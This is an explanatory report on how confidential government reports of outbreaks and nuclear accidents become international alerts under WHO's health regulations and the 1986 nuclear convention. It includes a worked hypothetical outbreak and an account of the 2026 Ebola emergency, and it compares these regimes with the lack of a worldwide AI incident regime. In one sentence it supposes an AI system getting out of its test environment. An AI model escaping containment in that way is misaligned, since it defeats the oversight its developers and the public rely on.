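# How confidential national reports become public global alerts in health, nuclear safety and AI

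## What has to happen before a government's private report becomes a global alert?

International agreements require governments to warn others about certain dangers that can cross borders. The International Health Regulations (2005), which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, cover disease. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, covers nuclear accidents and requires the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to pass warnings on. There is no such worldwide agreement for artificial intelligence (AI), although some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to a public authority.

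These warnings usually start when an official privately contacts a designated office, where staff have to work out whom they may tell. Some reports go no further, some reach every government, and a few lead to a public finding of a global emergency.

### Who receives the reports

WHO is the United Nations' health agency and has 194 member states. Its overview *International Health Regulations* lists a global early-warning function for public health among its duties. WHO has little money with which to reward or punish a government. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) reports that it can spend only 3.9% of its voluntary contributions as it chooses. Much of its influence therefore comes from what it tells other governments.

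The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Under the 1986 Convention, its main role is to receive a state's report of an accident and inform other states.

AI incident reports normally come from companies rather than states, and they go to domestic or European Union bodies. These may be emergency-management offices, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, or regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office. None of these bodies works on behalf of all the world's governments.

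### The six steps

1. *Detection.* Somebody notices the event: a doctor, a reactor operator, an engineer at an AI company. The news then has to reach a national authority, and anyone along the way can stop it by not looking or by not passing it on. WHO also looks for itself. Since 1997 it has worked with Canada's public health agency on a network that scans online media in several languages for signs of outbreaks.
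2. *Notification.* The state makes a formal report to an international body or to other states. Health officials have 24 hours after assessing the event; the nuclear Convention demands notification "forthwith". Only the government can take this step, and it can block it by doing nothing.
3. *Verification.* WHO may hear of an outbreak from an unofficial source, meaning the press, a laboratory, another state or anyone else besides the government concerned. It then asks that government to confirm the status of the event. The government can stall or deny, though a refusal does not necessarily end the matter.
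4. *Onward sharing.* The body that received a confidential report passes it to other governments. Staff at WHO or the IAEA do this, within their rules. The reporting state can hold things up wherever the rules require its agreement, and the staff may hesitate for fear of losing its cooperation.
5. *Publication.* The information goes to everyone. In the health system WHO decides, but only if the conditions for release are met.
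6. *Declaration.* An international body formally finds that the event is an international emergency. In health, WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern": an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The affected state can argue against the finding but has no veto.

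Events do not always follow this order. A newspaper may publish before any government notifies anyone, and a declaration can allow WHO to share a report it has been holding.

### Telling governments and telling the public

Article 11 of the International Health Regulations distinguishes between WHO informing governments and WHO informing the public, although people often say WHO has "gone public" when it has only written to health ministries.

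When a government notifies WHO of an outbreak, WHO may use the report to assess the event and offer help, but it may not make the report generally available to other governments unless the notifying state agrees or one of several conditions holds. WHO may share the report if it has declared a public health emergency of international concern or confirmed international spread. It may also share if there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out, or if the movement of people and goods calls for immediate international controls. WHO must consult the state about its intention to share, but the state cannot forbid it once a condition holds. Even then, WHO sends the information to governments "in confidence".

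WHO may publish what a state has reported to it only after making the information available to other governments, and only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. So until an emergency is declared, WHO can use a state's report to confirm or correct what is already public, but can hardly use it to announce an event first. After a declaration, the Director-General must inform all States Parties (the states bound by the Regulations) and then the general public.

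A health ministry that receives a confidential message can prepare its hospitals and change its border checks, while a traveller with a ticket to the affected city is unaware of the threat and outside scientists have nothing to examine. Publication also sets off reactions that no government controls, as tourists cancel trips and customers stop buying regardless of official advice.

In nuclear safety, the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires the IAEA to inform its member states, the parties to the Convention and any other state that the accident may physically affect. Recipients may use the technical details "without restriction" unless the notifying state supplied them in confidence. They can therefore publish most of what they receive, but nobody is required to.

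### Why governments stay silent

Reporting an outbreak can quickly cost a country money. According to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021), Mexico's exports of chilled and fresh pork to Japan fell by more than 60% during the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak. Kenya lost visitors because of an Ebola outbreak far from its borders. Neighbouring countries that depend on tourism may therefore press a government to play down an outbreak.

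The Regulations forbid needlessly restrictive measures against travel and trade. But *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2019) counted 47 states that put up barriers against countries with H1N1 although WHO had advised against them, and more than forty that restricted travel from countries with Ebola in 2014, close to a quarter of all countries each time. A health minister who knows these figures has little reason to expect the rules to protect her country if she reports an outbreak.

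Besides the financial cost, embarrassment and mistrust also discourage governments from reporting. An outbreak reflects badly on the officials who failed to prevent it, and foreigners may attach the country's name to the disease (American media frequently wrote of "Mexico's swine flu"). Indonesia stopped sharing influenza samples after it learned that laboratories had passed them on without its consent and that drug companies were patenting modified strains. Lencucha and Bandara conclude that silence can be a rational response to risk, which is a different problem from a lack of laboratories. *Concealing Disease*, a statistical analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, also found evidence that unwillingness contributes to late reports.

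Security is probably a bigger concern in nuclear safety and AI than in health, because a frank account of how a reactor failed, or of how an AI system got out of its test environment, also describes a weakness that a rival or a criminal could use.

### What confidentiality buys, and what it costs

A promise of confidentiality lowers these costs when the government is deciding whether to report. If the report goes only to WHO for now, nobody will close a border because of it, and the country won't lose a tourist season if the suspected outbreak turns out to be harmless. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, point out that reports can bring medical assistance and vaccines as well as restrictions. Confidentiality lets a government get the assistance first and face the restrictions later, or perhaps never, which should lead it to report sooner.

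If that is right, other countries bear the consequences. While WHO holds a report in confidence, doctors across the border do not know which symptoms to ask about, and passengers keep boarding planes. With AI, a near miss at one company (an event that did little harm but could have done a great deal) may reveal a flaw that other companies' systems share, and those companies cannot fix a flaw they have not heard of. The conditions in Article 11 are meant to limit this harm, as each describes a situation in which waiting puts others at risk. But somebody still has to judge whether a condition has been met, and much of the evidence will come from the government that would rather wait.

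The case for confidentiality also rests on incentives, and direct evidence that promising it speeds up reports is hard to find. Ge's work points to a different influence on reporting, WHO's power to alert its members without the affected country's consent. WHO lacked that power before the 2005 revision of the Regulations, which the 2003 SARS outbreak had made urgent. Ge examines what happened to reporting after WHO gained it.

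Her model has three players: a government with an outbreak, WHO, and the powerful states whose reaction matters. Those states choose how many resources *m* to send and how severe a ban *b* to impose. Their best responses are

*m* = μ(1 + α)/γ  and  *b* = max{(μ − α)/λ, 0}

where μ is how strongly they believe that the outbreak is severe, α (from 0 to 1) is how closely they are tied to the affected country in politics and trade, and γ and λ set the costs of sending resources and of imposing bans. Take an outbreak that everyone believes to be severe, so that μ = 1. A country with no ties (α = 0) gets resources of 1/γ and a ban of 1/λ. A fully integrated country (α = 1) gets twice the resources and no ban at all.

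The integrated government therefore reports regardless of WHO's powers. The isolated government stays silent as long as WHO thinks it has too much to lose by speaking without that government's consent. Once WHO is willing to speak without consent, silence no longer prevents the ban and slightly damages the government's reputation, so the isolated government reports too.

Ge then compares outbreak reports before and after the reform and finds an increase for states politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for states distant from China or Russia. The paper is a draft, and it measures reporting by counting items in Disease Outbreak News, which WHO itself publishes. So some of the increase may come from WHO writing more freely about isolated countries rather than from those countries reporting more candidly. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and *Global Public Health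 Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* similarly argues that a government gains less from hiding an outbreak if WHO can learn of it from someone else.

This is consistent with the case for confidentiality, but it suggests that the promise works best when a government gets some privacy for reporting an outbreak and may lose control over how the news becomes public if it hides one. The health rules tend to create this incentive, because the strict limits in Article 11 protect what a state reports about itself but do not cover what WHO picks up from the press in the same way.

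### How the rules bind

A reporting rule does little if the state with the outbreak never accepted it. WHO has an unusual advantage because it can make some rules binding without each member's express acceptance. The Centre for International Law's *1946 Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) lets the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, make binding law in two ways. The Assembly can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention binds each member only once that member accepts it. On a short list of technical subjects, including procedures to prevent the international spread of disease, the Assembly can also adopt regulations, which bind every member after due notice except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline.

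A government that does nothing is bound by the Health Regulations, whereas the nuclear Convention is an ordinary treaty that binds only those who consent to it. The Regulations therefore have more parties. WHO counts 196 States Parties, and Palestine's accession in December 2025 adds one. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the nuclear Convention, four of which are international organisations.

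However, states can reject amendments to the Health Regulations and remain bound by the older text. The latest amendments took effect in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states. Eleven states had rejected them, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil, and the other three had a start date one year later.

It is unclear whether the International Health Regulations still bind the United States. The US health department (HHS) announced on 22 January 2026, in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, that the country had left WHO, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* notes that WHO's rules require a departing member to settle its debts first. The Regulations have provisions for states that were never members, but they do not specify what happens to the obligations of a member that leaves.

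The table below shows whether an agreement open to states worldwide has a rule on each step. It does not rate how strong those rules are or how well states obey them, and the AI column leaves out domestic and EU laws.

| Step | Health: International Health Regulations | Nuclear accidents: 1986 Convention | AI: no worldwide agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes | No | No |
| Notification | Yes | Yes | No |
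| Verification | Yes | No | No |
| Onward sharing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration | Yes | No | No |

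## How can WHO act on reports a government has not made?

WHO can warn other countries about an outbreak that a government has not disclosed, but it must first learn of the outbreak and ask that government about it. The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations made both steps mandatory. If the government does not answer, WHO can still send the warning.

### The older rules and SARS

The predecessor of today's Regulations, which dated from 1951, required governments to report only the diseases on a list. The League of Nations had also used a list when it began circulating outbreak reports in 1926. Its telegrams covered cholera, plague, smallpox, yellow fever and typhus, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). By 2003 the 1951 Regulations listed only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so governments had no duty to report outbreaks of anything else, including previously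 unknown diseases. The 1951 Regulations were also written on the assumption that WHO would circulate what governments officially told it, and they made no provision for news from a doctor or a newspaper.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, exposed both gaps. The first known patients fell ill in November 2002 in southern China's Guangdong province. Late that month the Canadian network that scans online media picked up reports of an unusual flu outbreak there, but no international alert followed. On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong within a week. The same day ProMED, an email list where doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks, carried a question about rumours of deaths in Guangzhou, the provincial capital.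 The next day China's health ministry reported to WHO that there had been 305 cases and five deaths since mid-November.

By then the disease had been spreading for about three months. On 21 February an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. After hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong fell ill, WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Three days later it issued an emergency travel advisory that named the disease and listed symptoms for travellers, doctors and airlines to look for.

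Neither step had a clear basis in the Regulations. SARS was not on the list, and much of what WHO knew had not come from official notifications. WHO could rely only on its constitution, which describes it in general terms as the coordinating authority for international health work. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 before the outbreak ended in July 2003.

On 28 May 2003, during the outbreak, the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to take account of reports other than official notifications and to check them by epidemiological methods. WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), a draft that the chair of the negotiations wrote in January 2005, cites this resolution beside the article on unofficial sources. The Assembly adopted the new Regulations four months later, and they took effect in 2007.

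### What governments and WHO owe each other

Articles 5 to 10 cover the steps from detecting the first signs of an event to offering help. Article 5 requires states to build the capacity to detect and report events. It also requires WHO to assess whether an event could spread across borders and to collect information through its own surveillance, so WHO has a legal duty to scan the press.

Article 6 gives a state 24 hours to notify WHO of any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern. The 24 hours start only once the state has assessed the event using a short set of questions in Annex 2. According to Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*, a set of slides from WHO's public health intelligence unit, national authorities have 48 hours to assess urgent reports. A ministry can therefore notify WHO three days after it learns of an event without missing a deadline, and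 a report from a rural clinic may take days to reach the ministry. After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths. Article 7 applies the same duties to any unexpected or unusual event of this kind, whatever its origin, so a chemical leak or a lost radioactive source can also fall under the Regulations.

A ministry often cannot yet assess an event. Article 8 lets it consult WHO in that case, or when an event does not require notification. A consultation gets the same confidentiality as a notification, so a ministry can ask for advice about an unexplained cluster of deaths without calling it a potential emergency.

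Article 9 gives WHO the authority, which it lacked in 2003, to take reports from unofficial sources into account. It must assess these reports and tell the government concerned what it has heard. Before acting on a report, WHO must consult that government and "attempt to obtain verification", but it does not have to receive an answer.

Under the same article, WHO must pass on the information it receives from people who tip it off, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified", a phrase the Regulations do not define. The obvious case for confidentiality is a doctor who could lose her job or her freedom for contacting WHO. A government needs some detail to check a rumour, because it cannot investigate an outbreak at an unnamed hospital. But disclosure is the default, so the doctor has no guarantee that WHO will leave her name out of the verification request.

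Other governments must also inform WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, if an infected traveller, a contaminated shipment or a disease-carrying insect that has crossed a border gives them evidence of a health risk outside their territory.

Article 10 requires WHO to ask the state concerned to verify any unofficial report of a possible international emergency. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and supply the information it has on the event's status. WHO must also offer to work with the state to assess the risk, which can include sending experts. The experts need the government's consent, because WHO has no right to enter a country and inspect a hospital.

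If the state does not accept the offer and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" tell other governments what it knows, while taking the state's views into account. The word "should" is recent. The table compares the chair's draft of January 2005, the text the Assembly adopted (WHO, *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, 2005) and the later amendments (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024).

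| Rule | Draft, January 2005 | Adopted, May 2005 | In force since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for notification | 24 or 48 hours (still open) after receiving information | 24 hours after assessing it | Unchanged |
| Consultation on uncertain events | State may consult WHO | State may consult WHO | State should consult WHO |
| Information after a verification request | As soon as possible | Within 24 hours | Unchanged |
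| Identity of WHO's source | No rule | WHO may withhold it only where duly justified | Unchanged |
| WHO's messages to governments | No mention of confidentiality | In confidence | Unchanged |
| State does not accept WHO's offer | WHO may tell other states | WHO may tell them if the size of the risk justifies it | WHO should tell them if the size of the risk justifies it |

In the last months of the 2005 negotiations, governments accepted a stricter deadline for answering WHO's questions, but they also gave themselves more time to notify WHO and put new limits on what it could say about them. The 2024 amendments moved slightly back toward disclosure by saying that WHO "should" send a warning. "Should" is weaker than "shall", so WHO would not clearly break the rules by staying quiet, but an official who wants to send a warning can now cite the recommendation. The older wording still applies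 to the eleven states that rejected the amendments.

The deadlines in these articles apply to states. WHO must send necessary information "as soon as possible", but Articles 9 to 11 do not specify how soon it must request verification or how long it should wait for a ministry to reply before it turns to other governments.

### Which information WHO must keep from other governments

Article 11 opens with a duty to share. WHO must send all States Parties, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. The restriction on what a state has notified also covers consultations and other states' reports of a risk that has crossed a border. WHO may not make any of this information "generally available" to other governments unless the states concerned agree or one of these conditions holds:

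- A declared emergency, which now includes the more severe category of "pandemic emergency".
- Confirmed international spread. A rumour of a case abroad would not be enough, but a confirmed infection in a traveller could be.
- Control measures that are unlikely to work. The reason must lie in the disease agent, the contamination, or the animals or insects that carry it. An example might be a virus that has become established in mosquitoes across a wide region.
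- A lack of capacity in the affected state, perhaps because fighting has closed the clinics in the affected province.
- Travel or trade that calls for immediate international controls. Infections among pilgrims who are about to fly home to dozens of countries would probably qualify.

WHO's duty to consult the affected state first is bound to cause some awkward conversations. To use the condition on capacity, WHO officials have to tell a health minister that her country cannot cope, even though they may need her cooperation the following week. The phrase "generally available" may allow WHO to privately warn one neighbour that urgently needs the information, though Article 11 does not say so explicitly.

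Most of what WHO learns from unofficial sources falls outside the restriction. The next table shows how much depends on how the information arrived.

| How WHO learned of the event | Article | When WHO may inform all governments |
|---|---|---|
| Its own scanning of public sources | 5 and 9 | When they need the information to respond, after WHO has consulted the state and tried to obtain verification |
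| A doctor, laboratory or private organisation | 9 | As above |
| The state's answer to a verification request | 10 | Article 11 does not restrict it, unless the answer is itself a notification or consultation |
| The state's own notification | 6 | With the state's agreement or when a condition holds |
| The state's consultation with WHO | 8 | With the state's agreement or when a condition holds |
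| Another state's report of a cross-border risk | 9 | With the agreement of the states concerned or when a condition holds |

Because of these distinctions, WHO can circulate a blog post about an outbreak more freely than a neighbouring government's careful report of an infected traveller. The difference may be small in practice, since the traveller's infection is evidence of international spread, and the restriction on the report ends once WHO has confirmed that evidence.

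A harder problem arises when a state notifies WHO and then declines its help. Article 10 recommends that WHO share the information available to it if the risk is large, but Article 11 requires WHO to withhold information from the notification until one of that article's conditions is met. Those conditions do not include a refusal of help, and neither article specifies which rule takes precedence. WHO could avoid the conflict by sharing only information from other sources, if it has any.

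### When WHO may tell the public

The test for publishing restricted information is narrower: governments must already have it, the event must already be public, and people must need an independent account. It does not matter who made the event public. A report in a local newspaper is enough to meet that condition, so a government can stop WHO from publishing the information by keeping the story out of the press.

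Article 11's publication test does not cover information from unofficial sources, but WHO appears to apply it to its public notices anyway. The Fiji Ministry of Health's *World Disease Outbreak News* repeats WHO's explanation that these notices meet that test and do not cover every event to which WHO is responding.

### How WHO searches, and where it posts what it finds

WHO's main search tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which collects material from websites, social media and other public sources. According to WHO (2025), the system is free to member states, and health ministries use it alongside reports from hospitals and laboratories. WHO says more than 110 member states and about 30 organisations and networks use it. WHO released a new version with artificial intelligence features in October 2025.

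EIOS can only find reports that its sources make available. According to a 2025 EIOS newsletter, the system was no longer receiving new ProMED reports because ProMED had begun charging for subscriptions. WHO's analysts may still read ProMED in other ways, but their main search tool has lost a source that published one of the early questions about SARS.

In the week of 17 to 23 August 2026, WHO screened about 604,000 raw signals, meaning items that might point to a health threat, and picked out 31 for closer assessment. The week before, it screened about 628,000 and picked out 20, or roughly one in 31,000. Staff passed 14 of those 20 on for operational attention and verified two new events, or about one for every 314,000 signals screened. WHO published one public notice that week.

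More scanning does not seem to have produced many more confirmed outbreaks. According to Hamblion's slides, whose statistics run to 2022, WHO scanned 60,000 pieces of information and found 35 new events in an average month. WHO now screens about ten times that many items in a week, although it may count them differently. In *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that WHO assessed 472 events in 2025 and substantiated 396, or about 33 a month. Perhaps the additional material mostly repeats what WHO already knew. Someone also still has to check whether a rumour is true, which usually means asking a government.

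Governments often miss the 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's verification requests. Ramakrishnan, citing WHO's report to the 2026 Health Assembly, counts 255 requests in 2025, of which states answered 61% on time. He complains that the report leaves out what happened to the other 100 or so. Without that information, nobody outside WHO can tell whether a ministry answered after 30 hours or never answered. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked the Assembly why answers were delayed.

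It is also hard to tell whether governments are getting slower. Hamblion's figure for 2022 is 66%, but it covers replies within 24 to 48 hours. Some delays may be due to outdated contact details. WHO sends its requests to each country's National IHR Focal Point, an office that must be reachable at all times, and the Regulations require states to confirm its contact details every year. Only half of the focal points updated their details in 2023, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), though some of the others may have had nothing to change.

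When WHO decides to warn governments, it posts a notice on the Event Information Site, a secure website for the focal points. A typical notice covers the situation, the response so far, and WHO's own risk assessment and advice. WHO first sends the draft to the affected country's focal point, which Hamblion describes as an accuracy check. At the end of 2023 the site had 1,067 government-designated users, about five for each State Party. In 2025 WHO posted updates there on 88 events in 33 countries.

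WHO has published Disease Outbreak News for the public for more than 25 years. Between 10 and 50 people work on or approve each notice, which suggests that it is a poor tool for the first hours of an outbreak. The restricted site does not seem to cover many more outbreaks than the public notices do. In 2023 WHO posted about 47 single-country events there, while its public notices covered 51 events in 39 countries and seven more that involved several countries. The main advantage of the restricted site is probably that governments can get the news sooner or in more detail.

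Since June 2026 the *Weekly Epidemiological Record* has listed selected signals that WHO is still assessing, by region and type of hazard. The list for 15 to 21 June included an undiagnosed disease in Africa and a missing radioactive source in the Americas. It did not name the countries, so a doctor reading it could not tell whether to ask a patient about a recent trip.

### An invented case

Suppose a newspaper in a port city reports on a Monday that an illness local doctors cannot identify has killed eleven people in a week. The health ministry has not told WHO about the deaths.

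On Monday, the scanning system picks up the article, and a doctor at the hospital phones WHO's country office with a similar account. WHO decides that the event could become an international emergency, so it must ask the ministry for verification. It passes on what it has heard but withholds the doctor's name, because the police have recently arrested people for spreading rumours. It also offers to help investigate. It should not warn other governments yet, because the ministry has 24 hours to answer.

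On Tuesday, the deadline passes without a reply. The ministry has broken the rules, but Article 10 sets no penalty. WHO has now tried to obtain verification and may inform other governments if they need the information to respond. Those governments could do little about eleven deaths with no known cause and no sign of spread, so WHO could reasonably spend the day calling the ministry again and looking for other sources. If the patients had all worked at an international airport, WHO would have a good case for sending the warning at once.

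On Wednesday the doctor calls again. Four nurses who treated the patients are ill, which suggests that the disease passes from person to person. The ministry has still not answered the offer of help. Under Article 10, a state that "does not accept" the offer seems to include one that ignores it, and the risk now looks serious. WHO tells the ministry that it intends to inform other governments, sends it the draft notice and asks for its views. That evening WHO posts the notice on the Event Information Site. Hospitals abroad can start to prepare, while the public still has only the newspaper article.

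On Thursday, a neighbouring government reports that a traveller from the port has the same symptoms. WHO can use this report in its assessment, but may not circulate it without agreement until it has confirmed that the disease has crossed the border. WHO epidemiologists trace the traveller's contacts and confirm that afternoon that he caught the illness in the port. WHO then consults the ministry again and adds the case to its notice.

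On Friday, newspapers in several countries are covering the deaths, and some blame a chemical spill. Governments already have WHO's information, the event is public, and people need a reliable account, so WHO may publish a notice in Disease Outbreak News. That afternoon, the ministry finally notifies WHO. WHO can pass on the ministry's figures too, because the confirmed spread has already lifted the restriction. The Director-General may also start the separate procedure for declaring an emergency.

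If the ministry had notified WHO on Monday, WHO would have had to keep the ministry's case counts and laboratory results from other governments until Thursday, unless the ministry agreed to share them or another condition applied sooner. WHO could still have shared the newspaper article and the doctor's account. If no newspaper had printed the story, the doctor's calls could still have led to Wednesday's warning to governments, but WHO would have struggled to meet its own test for telling the public.

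## Who declares a global health emergency, and what follows?

WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. A committee of experts advises on the decision, but neither the committee nor the affected government can block it. Most declarations start with a government's report, and the Regulations include a short test of which events a government must report.

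### The Annex 2 test

Annex 2 is a flow chart for national health officials. Its questions do not apply to four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. A government must notify WHO of even a single case of any of these.

For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
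3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. Officials must also work through the questions for any event involving a disease on a second list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, but being on the list does not determine the answers. A few cholera cases in a country that has them every year might result in only one yes, or none.

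Under the fourth question, a likely overreaction abroad counts as a reason to notify. A minister who keeps quiet because she expects trade bans has therefore already answered yes to one of the questions.

The threshold of two yeses is low because notification means only that an event *may* be an international emergency. WHO substantiates hundreds of events a year, but it declared no new emergency in 2025. Still, the questions depend on words like "serious" and "significant", so a reluctant ministry can find grounds to answer no, and WHO cannot fill in the flow chart for a government.

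### How the Director-General decides

Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider: the information from the affected state, the Annex 2 test, the advice of the Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and the risk that the event will harm people's health, spread between countries or disrupt international traffic. It does not rank these factors or set a minimum number of cases.

A Director-General who thinks that an emergency is under way first consults the affected state about this preliminary finding. If the state agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which measures to recommend. If the two have not agreed within 48 hours, the Committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency, and the Director-General then makes the final decision.

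The declaration therefore doesn't require the affected state's consent. A government that objects can present its case to the Committee, but it cannot delay the meeting to do so. The Committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state, who may support its position. The state's strongest influence is probably informal, because WHO depends on its cooperation.

The Director-General picks the Committee's members for each event from a standing roster, and their views are only advice. In the 2022 mpox outbreak, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency. He still had to explain his decision, because WHO must send the Committee's views to all States Parties and then publish them.

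The 48-hour limit restricts how long a state can delay a decision once consultation has begun. Article 12 sets no deadline for starting the consultation, so a hesitant Director-General can wait for weeks without breaking a rule.

### What a declaration changes

After a declaration, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. These can include measures such as isolating patients and screening travellers, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The declaration also lifts the limits on sharing what the affected state has reported, and requires WHO to assess which vaccines, medicines and other products countries need and to help countries get them.

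Much of a declaration's practical effect comes from the attention it draws. Ministers who ignore a technical notice may read about a declared emergency in the newspaper and ask whether their own hospitals are ready. Donors may also respond, though no government has to contribute. WHO has a small emergency fund, which it can use without declaring an emergency. Three days after declaring the 2026 Ebola emergency, Tedros announced $3.4 million from this fund, in addition to $500,000 approved earlier (WHO, 2026).

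A declaration does not let WHO enter a country, and it does not stop other countries from imposing travel and trade barriers, as many did in 2009 and 2014.

WHO has declared nine emergencies since the Regulations took effect in 2007:

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | August 2010 |
| International spread of polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force in late 2025 |
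| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Microcephaly and other disorders linked to Zika virus | 1 February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, second declaration | 14 August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus | 17 May 2026 | Still in force in late November 2026 |

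Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026) also gives a total of nine declarations, from 12 occasions on which WHO convened an Emergency Committee. The 12 must be events rather than meetings, since the polio committee alone has met more than 40 times. The three events that did not lead to a declaration were Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a yellow fever outbreak in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in the western Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2018.

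### The 2026 Ebola emergency

Bundibugyo virus is related to the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks. Before 2026, it had caused only two known outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007–2008 and in the DRC in 2012. No licensed vaccine or specific treatment exists for it.

The first signal in 2026 came from unofficial reports on social media. On 5 May, staff at WHO's country office in the DRC saw reports of severe illness and deaths around Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri. This account comes from WHO's risk assessment of 22 May, which a blog reproduced as *#Bundibugyo virus disease, #DRC (with exportation to #Uganda)* (2026). In its first public notice on the outbreak, WHO (2026) said the alert included four health workers who had died within four days.

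An unidentified illness that kills four health workers in four days is both serious and unusual. It therefore met two of the criteria for notifying WHO, and the ministry did not need a laboratory result to do so. If the ministry had known on 5 May what WHO's office knew, the 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification would have run out on 8 May. WHO heard from the national emergency operations centre on 14 May.

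Part of the delay was technical. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit that cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, and all came back negative. A field team investigated on 13 May, and the national laboratory in Kinshasa, more than a thousand kilometres away, then found the virus in eight samples. But according to the risk assessment, the authorities were also slow to verify the first signal. Fighting in Ituri and the similarity of early Ebola to malaria would have slowed any government, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to reluctance.

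It is also unclear when the formal notification arrived. WHO's risk assessment says national authorities "notified" WHO in the message of 14 May, but its first public notice, which covers events up to 16 May, says staff were still following up with both countries' focal points on "the official IHR notification". Perhaps the emergency centre passed on the results and the formal notification came later. By then the notification hardly mattered, because both governments had publicly declared outbreaks on 15 May.

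Uganda's outbreak began with an elderly man who had travelled from the DRC to a hospital in Kampala, where he died on 14 May. A second traveller tested positive in Kampala on 16 May. Two apparently unconnected cases so close together in a foreign capital suggested that many more people were infected in Ituri than the eight confirmed by laboratory tests.

Tedros consulted both countries' health ministers and declared an emergency early on Sunday 17 May. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he gave reasons under each part of the definition:

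- The event was extraordinary because of the 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, the uncertainty about the outbreak's true size, the insecurity in the region, and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment.
- It endangered other states because the virus had already reached Uganda.
- It needed international coordination to establish the extent of the outbreak and to expand the response.

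He also thanked both governments for their "frankness". WHO had reason to be polite, as it still needed their help. Five days later, WHO's risk assessment listed the delays in verification.

Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the Emergency Committee, which saved about two days. He told the World Health Assembly on 19 May that he "did not do this lightly" (transcript, WHO, 2026). Article 12 leaves some doubt about whether he could declare first. Where the affected states agree that there is an emergency, it calls for the Committee's views only on recommendations, which supports what he did, but it also lists the Committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider before deciding. The Committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so the doubt had no consequences this time.

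Early declarations rest on unsettled facts, and WHO's documents on this one conflict. The declaration originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which WHO removed after a second test came back negative. WHO's first public notice dates the declaration to 16 May instead of 17 May. The declaration reports eight positives from 13 samples tested, while the risk assessment reports eight from 20. WHO also described a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms on 25 April and confirmation on 14 May, which are 19 days apart. The two Kampala cases were enough to show international spread, so these inconsistencies don't undermine the decision. Waiting for consistent figures would have delayed the declaration much longer.

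### From the May advice to the November update

With the declaration, WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. Its formal recommendations followed on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) and varied by group of countries. The DRC and Uganda were to screen departing travellers and report cases to WHO every day. Their neighbours were to prepare laboratories and response teams. WHO asked governments to discourage travel to affected areas and to report any restrictions they imposed, but it did not recommend that any country suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers. It also asked every country for a quarterly progress report.

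The Committee met again on 18 August. Tedros kept the emergency in place and issued new recommendations on 24 August, according to EMPHNET's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The May recommendations should have expired two days earlier, so unless WHO had extended them, none were in force for those two days. This probably made little difference, because the recommendations are not binding.

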